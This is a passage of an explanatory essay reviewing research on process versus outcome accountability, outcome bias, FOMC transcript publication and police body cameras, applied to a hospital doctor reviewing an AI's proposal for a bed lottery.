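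*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments on how people learn to predict something from several cues. In a hospital version of the task, people would predict how long patients stay from their age, temperature and blood pressure, and learn the correct answer after each prediction. Process accountability improved predictions when each cue independently added to or subtracted from the total. This advantage did not extend to tasks where the meaning of one cue depended on another, and Patil and colleagues report that outcome accountability did better on those tasks.

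The lottery decision partly has that second structure, because a doctor can't decide how much a patient's low survival estimate should count until she knows whether it is low because of untreated poverty. But de Langhe and colleagues' participants learned from repeated corrections, which the doctor won't get for her moral judgment.

Patil and colleagues raise a broader problem with these comparisons. Process-accountable participants usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel that the researchers valued their views. In several experiments, including the two on probabilities and cues, outcome-accountable participants had no interview and were only offered money. The difference in performance might come from feeling respected, or from having to explain anything at all. If so, a hospital could get part of the benefit through its wording, for instance by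 asking the doctor to "help us understand" her decision instead of telling her to defend it.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Sluga reports that most direct comparisons published before his dissertation favoured process accountability, but that independent researchers had almost never tried to repeat them. When they did, the results were disappointing.

*Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment* (Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments based on Simonson and Staw's. The first copied the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, and the second used a larger sample and put more pressure on participants. Neither process nor outcome accountability affected how much people committed to the failing project. This casts serious doubt on the original result, though accountability could still matter when real money and careers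 are at stake.

Sluga's replication of de Langhe and colleagues' experiment was more successful. Process-accountable participants again made somewhat better predictions, but the effect was about half the original size and the statistical evidence was weaker. The advantage was especially small when some cues were useless, which is discouraging for the doctor because the AI may include many irrelevant facts.

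Sluga also asked his participants how confident they were in their predictions. Their confidence was about equally realistic under both kinds of accountability, unlike in Siegel-Jacobs and Yates's experiment. But Sluga's study was not an exact replication, because his participants were accountable for their predictions and not for their confidence in them.

In another of Sluga's experiments, participants chose between two options using several cues and learned whether they had chosen correctly. In one version, the best strategy was to weigh all the cues. In the other, it was to use only the most reliable cue on which the options differed. Sluga expected outcome accountability to help in the second version, because people who answer only for results are free to use a crude rule that works. Outcome-accountable participants did slightly better in both versions, even though careful weighing should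 have favoured the process-accountable group in the first. Process-accountable participants didn't search the information more systematically either.

In several studies, Sluga also used a questionnaire to ask people how analytically they had approached the task. De Langhe and colleagues had found higher scores under process accountability. Of Sluga's four comparisons, two showed a weaker effect in the same direction, one showed no meaningful effect, and one showed an effect about as large as the original but in the opposite direction. He concludes that his results don't justify a general preference for process accountability.

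### Forecasters over ten months

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers, who included Tetlock and Mellers, randomly assigned 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament to one of three kinds of accountability. Over ten months, participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date, and revise their answers as events developed.

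All of them first received training in good forecasting, which included looking up how often similar events had happened before. What they answered for then differed:

- **Outcome:** only the accuracy of their forecasts.
- **Process:** the quality of their forecasting. Half of the score came from behaviour that had accompanied accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from trained forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well they applied the training.
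- **Hybrid:** both, with equal weight.

For each group, the researchers averaged the members' forecasts and calculated the Brier score of the average. The last column converts each score into the probability a forecaster would have given to the correct answer if they had got that score on every two-option question.

| Accountability | Brier score (lower is better) | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
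| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

Outcome accountability did best, but only slightly better than process accountability (Cohen's *d* = 0.23, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect). The gap was even smaller for individual forecasters, and was not statistically significant on one of the two measures of accuracy. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on questions later in the season.

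This suggests that people who answered for results learned more from them. But the groups also received different feedback. Outcome-accountable forecasters saw their accuracy scores whenever a question closed, about three times a month. Process-accountable forecasters learned what had happened, but didn't get a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until after the season. Better feedback may therefore explain some of the outcome group's advantage, and a hospital could provide it without evaluating anyone on results.

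Any accountability also seemed better than none. A group with outcome accountability scored 0.282, and a group with none scored 0.411. This gap is about twice the difference between outcome and process accountability, but the forecasters in the two groups weren't well matched.

Different guidelines might have helped the process group more, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge, though theirs were better tested than most organisations' guidelines are. It would be hard to argue from their results that a hospital should always judge the process or always judge the outcome.

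### Decisions that no result can settle

The forecasters could learn from results because each of their questions eventually had a definite answer, which the doctor's moral question never will.

Suppose the lottery causes two additional deaths and gives beds to 15 patients whom the old rule would have excluded. A reviewer who cares most about saving lives will call it a failure, while one who cares most about not penalising the poor may call it a success. They agree about what happened but judge it differently, for the same reasons they disagreed before the lottery started. If the hospital holds the doctor accountable for the outcome, it is in effect holding her accountable to the reviewer's moral views, which she may try to guess.

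Even the number of additional deaths is hard to establish. Tetlock and Mellers list several reasons why forecasts about policy are hard to score, and two apply here. A forecast of a policy's effects can't be tested if nobody adopts the policy, so if the doctor refuses the lottery, nobody will learn whether the AI's estimate for it was right. If she accepts it, an outside shock such as the flu season can make a sound estimate look wrong.

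Reviewers may still base their judgment on a visible harm. Suppose the ward draws lots 60 times in a winter, and each time there is a 3% chance that a patient with excellent prospects loses and then dies. The chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or 84%. So even if the lottery is the right policy, it will probably lead to a death that looks like proof the policy was a mistake.

### How results influence reviewers

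Reviewers who intend to judge only the reasoning can still let the result influence them. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed this in five experiments with undergraduates, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. Participants read about other people's medical decisions or gambles and rated the quality of the thinking or the competence of the decision-maker. In one case, a surgeon operated on a man with heart disease, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants judged such decisions more favourably if they turned out well, although they understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. When asked, participants said that they shouldn't take the result into account.

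Baron and Hershey suggest that knowing the result makes the arguments on one side more noticeable. If a patient dies after losing the draw, the reviewer may pay more attention to the doctor's sentence about additional deaths and less to her paragraph about poverty. In the gambles, participants also rated a person's thinking as better when the option that person had rejected turned out badly. So if a neighbouring hospital tries a lottery and it fails, the doctor who refused one may look wise even if her reasons were poor.

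Professionals make the same mistake about their own field. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case.

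The severity of the injury significantly affected judgments in 15 of the 21 cases. When the researchers made a temporary injury permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. When they made a permanent injury temporary, it rose by 28.

It can be rational to take a bad result as evidence of bad care. A short case description leaves things out, and a permanent injury might suggest that the anaesthetist made a mistake missing from the description. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a colleague was careless, and careless treatment causes permanent injury twice as often as careful treatment. After learning of a permanent injury, he should raise the odds of carelessness from 1 to 4 to 2 to 4, or 33%. But if he already knows everything the colleague did, the injury adds no information about the care, and his estimate should stay at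 20%.

A reviewer with a full persuasion record should therefore have less reason to rely on the result. He can see the AI's argument, the doctor's questions and the answers she got, whereas he can't see from a case summary how an anaesthetist handled the equipment. He still can't see the doctor's private thoughts, so he might learn a little about them from the result. But a flu season or an unlucky draw has almost nothing to do with how carefully she thought.

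A hospital could test its own reviewers with Caplan and colleagues' method by giving half of them a record that ends with an uneventful winter and the other half the same record with a patient's death added. If the second group rated the doctor's reasoning much lower, the hospital would know that telling reviewers to ignore results was not enough.

### Reviewing before the outcome is known

The obvious solution is for the reviewer to evaluate the decision before he can know how it turned out. The hospital could do this in three steps:

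1. A few days after the decision, the reviewer receives the persuasion record and the information that was available to the doctor. He receives nothing about what has happened to patients since.
2. He writes his evaluation of her reasoning, and the software locks it.
3. Months later, a different person compares the AI's factual claims with what happened. The doctor and the people who maintain the AI receive the results, but the first evaluation of her reasoning stands.

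In an intensive-care unit, patients may die within hours, so even a quick review will sometimes happen after the outcome is known. The hospital can then remove the outcome from the file, but in a small unit the reviewer may already have heard about it, which is a reason to use reviewers from other hospitals.

An early review can also prevent harm. If the reviewer notices that the AI never supported its estimate of additional deaths, the hospital can delay the lottery and ask for the evidence. However, a reviewer who has approved the decision might defend it if things go wrong, so the third step needs someone else.

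A bereaved family or a court will still start from the death, regardless of the locked evaluation. The doctor knows this, so an early review may do little to reduce defensive decisions unless the hospital promises to rely on the locked evaluation when someone complains. Early review also does nothing about a reviewer who thinks lotteries are irresponsible, because he can dislike her decision on the first day as easily as after the winter.

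Reviewers should still consider results, because they are the only check on many of the AI's factual claims. If the AI told the doctor to expect two additional deaths and there were probably ten, the hospital needs to know. One such error could be bad luck, but consistent underestimates are good evidence of a fault. The hospital could also ask doctors to write down their own forecasts, such as the probability that a losing patient with good prospects will die within a month, and score those forecasts over many decisions. This would give doctors some of the feedback the forecasters had, though it wouldn't settle the moral question.

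### Reviewing refusals as well as acceptances

Hospitals investigate bad outcomes, and a lottery the doctor refused can't produce one. If reviewers mainly read about accepted proposals, doctors will learn that they can avoid a review by refusing.

The hospital will also misjudge its doctors. Suppose an AI makes 100 sound arguments and 100 flawed ones at each of two hospitals:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
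|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments accepted | 60 | 30 |
| Flawed arguments accepted | 20 | 10 |
| Share of accepted arguments that were flawed | 25% | 25% |
| Share of refused arguments that were sound | 33% | 44% |

A reviewer who reads only the accepted arguments will find the same share of mistakes at both hospitals. He has to read the refusals to learn that doctors at hospital B turned down 70 of the 100 sound arguments.

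Each hospital should therefore choose records at random from both groups, at the same rate. The doctor then can't reduce her chance of a review by refusing. If she can refer proposals to the ethics committee, the hospital should include referrals too, or doctors will use them to avoid review.

Refusals are harder to evaluate than acceptances because they leave the reviewer no outcome to examine. But this makes little difference if he is supposed to judge the reasoning before the outcome is known. He can check the same things in a refusal as in an acceptance, such as whether the overseer answered the AI's strongest point and whether her reasons would also rule out the policy she kept. A doctor who refuses the lottery because "patients could die" gives a reason that applies equally to the survival ranking.

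Judging by results can also discourage doctors from checking claims they have good reason to doubt. If a doctor spends 20 minutes checking one of the AI's claims and it turns out to be true, a reviewer might think she wasted time that her patients needed. Auditors have a similar problem when they investigate a well-founded suspicion and find nothing. The reviewer should ask whether the claim was worth checking, given what the doctor knew at the time, and give her the same credit whether it was true or false.

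### When process review rewards good paperwork

If the reviewer never considers results, a doctor can get a good review by writing convincing reasons. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can turn into a ritual that protects an organisation from awkward questions, and that it can lead people to spend their effort showing superiors how rigorous they are. For example, if a hospital's checklist required two objections to every proposal, doctors would after a few months have two standard objections ready to paste into the record.

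In Chang and colleagues' forecasting tournament, the process-accountable group wrote the most persuasive reasons but made the least accurate forecasts, so a reviewer who ranked the three groups by persuasiveness would have put it first. Other forecasters read participants' reasons and could then change their own forecasts. Reasons from the process-accountable group led to a change 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. When readers did change their forecasts, their accuracy improved by the same amount on average, whichever group had written the reasons.

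When the persuasive reasons led readers to change their forecasts, the forecasts improved 85% of the time, so process accountability helped people share what they knew. This is valuable in a hospital, where other doctors may face the same proposal. But it means the clarity of a doctor's reasons is better evidence of how useful they will be to her colleagues than of how good her judgment is.

Formal procedures can also make the problem worse. In most laboratory experiments on process accountability, participants didn't know what the reviewer considered a good process, so they had to think about what would be broadly defensible. Patil and colleagues point out that real organisations usually have official procedures, and people can satisfy a reviewer by following even poor ones. With a detailed checklist, the hospital's doctors would know what the reviewer wants, which would remove the uncertainty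 that may have produced the benefit in the laboratory.

Reviewers may also prefer reasoning that looks thorough to reasoning that works. Sluga cites research in which simple rules that ignore most of the information predict at least as well as complicated ones, and a warning that doctors may resist such rules for fear of lawsuits. In his own study, most professional loan officers weighed many factors when comparing companies, while earlier studies had found that most police officers and airport customs officers relied on a single factor. He suggests that having to justify loans to others may be one reason, but the part of his study that varied accountability was too imprecise to confirm it.

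The doctor could have a good, simple reason for refusing the lottery, for instance that the AI couldn't give a source for its main number. One sentence saying so may be enough. A reviewer who expects a balanced page would mark her down for writing only that sentence, and she might write a balanced page next time instead.

A hybrid system reduces this risk, because good paperwork alone doesn't earn a full score. In the tournament, the hybrid group's combined forecasts were almost as accurate as the outcome group's, and its written reasons were almost as persuasive as the process group's. Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar arrangement in finance, where traders can profit from being right if they stay within the firm's risk limits, but can lose their jobs for making "too much money" by breaking them. The hospital could score the doctor's factual forecasts over many decisions, and separately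 have reviewers judge how she weighed deaths against fairness. Only the forecast score would be checked against results, so the hospital should not combine the two.

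## What happened when officials' deliberations and encounters were recorded

In the forecasting tournament and most of the other experiments, researchers decided who would be held accountable, and for what. Politicians and managers have also imposed recording on officials during their ordinary work. American central bankers talked differently after they learned that transcripts of their private meetings would become public. When an American police department gave cameras to about half of its patrol and station officers, researchers could find no change in how the police behaved.

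### Transcripts the committee didn't know about

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve in Washington and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. All take part in the discussion, but only 12 can vote at a time.

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes how transcripts of the committee's meetings became public. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, under pressure from a congressman who wanted the Fed to be more open, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. In February 1995, it formally extended this policy to future meetings, as most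 members had expected since late 1993.

Economists treat this as a natural experiment, meaning that an outside event changed people's circumstances much as an experimenter might have. The committee opened up for reasons other than unhappiness with its discussions, and the news surprised most members. Their job stayed the same and their meetings were still taped, so the main change was that they now expected strangers to read their words. The doctor would experience a similar change if she already knew that the hospital stored her conversation and then learned that someone would read it.

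However, there was no comparison committee whose deliberations stayed secret. The economy changed during the 1990s, and President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. The Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections.

### Less disagreement with the chairman

Greenspan warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" because members would stop trying out half-formed ideas. Counting how often members disagreed with him is one way to check this.

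Their votes are a poor guide, because the committee valued consensus. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted when members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. By her corrected figures, voting members disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members without a vote disagreed aloud 19.3% of the time. Meade suggests that members with small objections may have voiced them to influence later decisions, then voted with the chairman to avoid weakening the Fed. A hospital that stored only "accept" or "refuse" would miss objections of this kind.

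*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared members' voiced opinions before and after the change and found that members became more reluctant to dissent once they knew about the transcripts. An earlier version of the paper reported this effect for opinions on both the interest rate and the committee's stated leaning about future rate changes.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) found a similar drop between 1970 and 2008. It counted members as disagreeing when they recommended a rate at least a quarter of a percentage point away from the chairman's. Governors disagreed 29% of the time under secrecy. After the change, their disagreement rate fell by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the regional presidents. This comparison covers several chairmen and very different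 economic conditions, which the researchers could only partly account for.

Publishing deliberations might discourage disagreement because outsiders can mistake disagreement for incompetence. If competent people usually reach the right answer, they usually agree with each other, so someone who disagrees looks less competent. A doctor who disagrees with an AI that has a good reputation could look less competent for the same reason.

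Suppose the AI says that the survival estimates are too low for poor patients, and the reviewer believes the AI is right about such questions 90% of the time. He also believes that half of all doctors are good, that good doctors are right 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, and that doctors and the AI make mistakes independently.

1. A good doctor agrees with the AI when both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
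2. For a weak doctor, the probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.
3. A good doctor therefore disagrees with the AI 18% of the time and a weak one 42% of the time.
4. If she disagrees, the reviewer's probability that she is good falls from 50% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.42) = 30%. If she agrees, it rises to 59%.

A doctor who cares about her reputation therefore has an incentive to agree, even before the reviewer reads her reasons. She has less to fear from disagreeing if he reads them and can tell good reasons from bad.

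### Comparing newcomers with veterans

Hansen and colleagues studied what members talked about as well as whether they dissented. Their software sorted words into 40 topics, each a weighted list of words that tend to occur together. One topic was mostly about inflation, for example, and another about trade. The software then estimated how much of each member's speech belonged to each topic.

Hansen and colleagues used these estimates to select the topics that best predicted disagreement with Greenspan. They then measured how concentrated each member's attention was among those topics by adding up the squares of the topic shares. A member who divides her attention equally among four topics scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If she spends 70% of it on one topic and 10% on each of the others, she scores 0.52.

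In a simple before-and-after comparison of discussions about interest-rate policy, members afterwards spoke about 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also used 45% more numbers. This looks like a move from conversation towards prepared speeches, but editing or a changing economy could explain part of the change.

The researchers therefore compared members who were new to the Fed with long-serving ones. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so she has more reason to worry about what they will read. Anything that affected the whole committee equally, such as a recession, should cancel out.

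After the change, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by 4.2 more than that of colleagues with 20 more years of experience, a difference equal to about half the earlier average. The comparison is meant to isolate the effect of having more reputation at stake. For example, if newcomers had gone from 8 numbers per meeting to 14 while veterans went from 8 to 10, two of the newcomers' six additional numbers might reflect something that affected everyone, and the other four would be the effect of reputation.

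The table shows these additional changes among newcomers as a percentage of the average before transparency. It separates the discussion of the economy, for which members had prepared for weeks, from the later discussion of policy, in which they reacted to Greenspan's proposal.

| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | −6% (not significant) | −34% |
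| Questions asked | −3% (not significant) | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | −5% (not significant) | +9% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers also raised topics their colleagues talked about less. Hansen and colleagues conclude that transparency made newcomers prepare better, but made them conform more once they had to respond to the chairman.

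A test with an imaginary change in October 1990 found almost no such differences, which makes it less likely that newcomers were already diverging from veterans. The evidence on dissent is weaker than the rest. Hansen and colleagues estimated dissent from the topics members discussed, but when they used Meade and Stasavage's record of voiced dissent, newcomers and veterans did not differ significantly.

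Veterans may also have changed because of the transcripts, and the comparison can't detect a change that both groups shared.

The doctor's conversation is more like the policy discussion, because she has to respond to the AI's proposal within minutes. If she reacts as the newcomers did, she may write longer replies with more figures but ask fewer questions. That would leave her worse off overall, because asking is how she finds out that the AI has no estimate of the additional deaths. Her figures may also come from the AI, which would make them weak evidence of how well she prepared. To get the better preparation, a hospital would have to give her the proposal well before the conversation.

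### Weighing preparation against conformity

Better preparation should make a member's statements more informative, while conformity should make them less so. To see which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured influence roughly as search engines rank web pages. A member counts as influential if her colleagues later take up her topics, especially if those colleagues are influential themselves. They compared each member's topics in the economic discussion with everyone's topics in the policy discussion that followed, and compared policy discussions from one meeting to the next.

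Newcomers became more influential relative to veterans after 1993. Their influence from one meeting to the next rose by an additional 1% to 6% on the whole committee, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, and by 2% to 12% on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues infer that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity, but add that this alone doesn't show monetary policy improved.

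Even the inference about preparation is open to doubt. If a newcomer sticks to the topics that the committee usually discusses, those topics will probably come up again at the next meeting, and she will look influential even though she followed everyone else. The results within meetings are harder to explain this way, because newcomers were raising less common topics in the economic discussion. But those results are less consistent, and only one of three measures of influence on Greenspan showed even a marginally significant increase.

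Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate how often members were right. In their model, each meeting takes place in either a boom, when rates should be higher, or a recession, when they should be lower. Some members are experts who always know which it is. The others have imperfect information, may lean towards higher or lower rates, and want outsiders to think they are experts. The researchers estimated these characteristics from members' recommendations and calculated how well the committee would have decided under secrecy and under transparency.

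Although secrecy did better in booms, transparency led to more correct recommendations overall, mainly because members suppressed their personal leanings to appear competent and unbiased. This suggests that transparency can improve recommendations even if people don't think harder. For example, a doctor who dislikes lotteries just because she trained in a hospital that ranked patients might set that preference aside if she expects it to make her look prejudiced.

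The estimate's accuracy depends on the model's, because the researchers had no independent list of right answers to check the recommendations against. The lesson is also harder to apply to moral decisions. A habitual preference for high interest rates is a bias if it persists when the economy needs low ones, but a doctor's strong concern for poor patients might be a bias or a moral insight. If she hides it to look impartial, her decision may get worse.

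Transparency also made regional presidents pay more attention to local conditions. When unemployment in a president's district went from 3 points below the national rate to about 3 points above it, the typical president went from recommending an interest rate slightly higher than the one adopted to one slightly lower. Iaryczower and colleagues found no significant relationship between local unemployment and recommendations under secrecy. The presidents may have been thinking of readers in their own districts. If a doctor's colleagues can read her persuasion record, she might argue for whatever suits her own ward.

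### Police officers with cameras

Police departments introduced body cameras partly because they expected people to behave better when recorded. According to The Lab @ DC's *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Metropolitan Police Department Body-Worn Camera Program*, officials in Washington, D.C., also hoped for more accountability and for footage that could serve as evidence.

Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, tested these hopes by randomly assigning 1,189 of the city's officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them. The officers mostly followed the assignment. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 in the other group.

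The researchers followed every officer for at least seven months. They measured uses of force, civilian complaints, arrests, tickets and what happened to charges in court, and found no statistically significant effect on any of them. The ranges in the table are calculated from the researchers' standard errors.

| Per 1,000 officers per year | Estimated effect of cameras | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
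| Uses of force | +74 | −97 to +245 |
| Civilian complaints | +57 | −23 to +137 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | −128 | −671 to +415 |

Yokum and colleagues describe a series of earlier trials in Britain and the United States in which cameras seemed to increase the use of force at some sites and reduce it at others. Complaints fell in some trials but not in others. Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations* reports that the most commonly cited study, a 2012 experiment in Rialto, had suggested that cameras calm people down.

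Several of these trials were small, so chance could have produced some of the differences. Others assigned cameras to shifts, so the same officer might wear a camera on Monday and not on Tuesday. If she behaved on Tuesday as she had with the camera on, the trial would understate the camera's effect. That could hide a real effect, but it is unlikely to produce a false one.

Cameras might also work in some cities and not in others. Yokum and colleagues accept this, but they found no significant effect in any of Washington's seven police districts, which differed considerably. The effect may also depend on how freely officers can choose when to record. Washington's rules required officers to start recording as soon as a call came in, and they nearly always complied.

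The cameras in Washington could also have changed how officers without them behaved, since about a third of calls involved officers with and without cameras. But force and complaints did not change across the department after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones may already have had whatever effect a camera can have, though the researchers also found no effect at night, when fewer other people are filming. Officers may also forget about the camera or get used to it.

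Prior accountability is another plausible explanation, as it was for the professional pilots. Officers in both groups already had to report their uses of force, and civilians could complain about any of them to the department or to an independent office. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding video to existing accountability.

Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcomes it measures. An officer could have sworn less or explained himself better without changing how often he used force, and these data would not have shown it. Most of the changes on the FOMC were in how members talked, so a count of their votes would have revealed very little. In the interrogation experiment, detectives who knew about the camera also changed how they talked, using different persuasion tactics. A hospital that measured only how many lotteries its doctors accepted could easily conclude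 that review had no effect.

### Discussion that moves off the record

A fall in recorded dissent could mean that members kept quiet or that they had already argued in private. Economists who model expert committees predict that members who must publish their debates will settle them beforehand in informal meetings.

Open-meeting laws try to prevent this. In the United States, the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 requires many federal bodies to announce their meetings and make decisions in public. The FOMC doesn't have to follow the Act, but according to Hansen and colleagues it stays close to the Act's rules while keeping its meetings closed. Under those rules, the whole committee can't meet privately beforehand, but two members can still talk.

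Laurence Meyer, a former governor quoted by Hansen and colleagues, recalled that Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain his views and which policy he was leaning toward. Meyer's account doesn't show whether Greenspan made these visits because of the transcripts.

The governors work in the same complex as the chairman, while most presidents are in other cities. If private conversations explained the changes in the meetings, the changes should be weaker among presidents. Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they left out the governors. But in Iaryczower and colleagues' study, governors' disagreement with the chairman fell more than presidents' did, as one would expect if governors were settling their differences with him during his visits. The larger drop could equally mean that governors cared more about their reputations, as the researchers'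 model suggests.

Between 1989 and 1997, the committee held 27 telephone conferences before November 1993 and only eight afterwards. (Five of the 27 took place in October 1993, to discuss the dispute over transparency.) Members who wanted to avoid the record might have held more of these calls, since they had no fixed structure and transcripts of some early ones are missing. The drop counts against a general move to conference calls, but the figures don't cover calls between two people.

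The FOMC evidence thus doesn't establish whether transparency or open-meeting rules pushed discussion into private channels, but it does show where a hospital should look for private discussion. The doctor could telephone a colleague, try out her objections on a different AI, or wait until the next shift and discuss the proposal in the corridor.

The Bank of England deliberately keeps part of its policymakers' deliberations private. Members of its Monetary Policy Committee debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read out prepared explanations of their positions on the second. In 2015, the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after an eight-year delay, but not transcripts of the first. Hansen and colleagues approve of this arrangement because the prospect of publication should improve the prepared explanations without making the debate sterile.

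The arrangement followed a 2014 review by Kevin Warsh. In Hays's *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Meade says she expects Warsh to seek more open debate at the Fed too.

A hospital could copy the Bank by letting the doctor think and consult colleagues in private, then asking her for a considered explanation. But it should record the AI's conversations, including any earlier one in which the AI prepared her for its proposal. Central bankers who meet in private are all members of the committee, and none of them can talk separately with every colleague at once, as an AI could.

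### Who reads the record, and when

The two cases differ in almost everything that might make a record matter. The last column gives the hospital's arrangement from the original example.

| | FOMC transcripts | Washington body cameras | The doctor's persuasion record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely readers | Anyone, including economists and future employers | Investigators and prosecutors | A clinician, lawyer or inspector |
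| Delay | Five years | Depends on whether a complaint or case arises | Three months |
| Chance of review | Publication is almost certain | Probably low for most videos | Depends on how many records the hospital reviews |
| Duty to explain | None created by publication | Officers already had to report force | Only if the hospital adds one |

FOMC members changed how they deliberated even though the transcripts wouldn't be published for five years. A record can therefore still do harm or good when its release is delayed, at least if the people recorded will still care about their reputations when it comes out. After five years, readers will also know how the economy turned out, so they may show the same outcome bias as the anaesthetists who reviewed their colleagues.

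The chance of review may explain more. An officer in the trial who uploaded 665 videos of 11 minutes each produced over 120 hours of footage a year, and all the officers with cameras together produced about 145,000 hours. Nobody could watch more than a small part of that, whereas an FOMC member could be confident that every financial journalist in the country would have access to their most embarrassing sentence.

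A persuasion record is much quicker to read than a video is to watch, so a hospital can make its doctors more certain that it will review some of their decisions. If it reviews a random 5% of records and a doctor decides on 40 proposals a year, there is an 87% chance that it will review at least one of her decisions that year. She would still know that any particular conversation will probably go unread.

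The comparison gives some support to the idea that people respond more to expected readers than to recording itself. The FOMC's recording stayed the same while its expected readership grew, and members changed their behaviour. In Washington, recording increased greatly while the people who judged the officers presumably stayed the same, and behaviour did not measurably change. But central bankers prepare statements for weeks and police officers sometimes have only seconds to act, so the difference between their jobs could explain the results just as well. Doctors fall between the two, with a quarter of an hour at a keyboard.

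She would also face one reviewer who can ask her questions, while FOMC members faced the public and didn't have to explain themselves to anyone in particular. Someone who expects questions may prepare answers, as in Tetlock's experiments with unknown audiences, rather than the speech they could prepare for readers alone.

Neither case measured whether anyone made a morally better decision. Iaryczower and colleagues assumed that each interest-rate decision had a correct answer, which depended on the state of the economy. Yokum and colleagues counted uses of force without judging whether each one was justified. An officer who holds back to look good on camera may fail to protect someone. For the same reason, a hospital would learn little from counting the lotteries its doctors accept unless it also tested the doctors on sound and flawed arguments.
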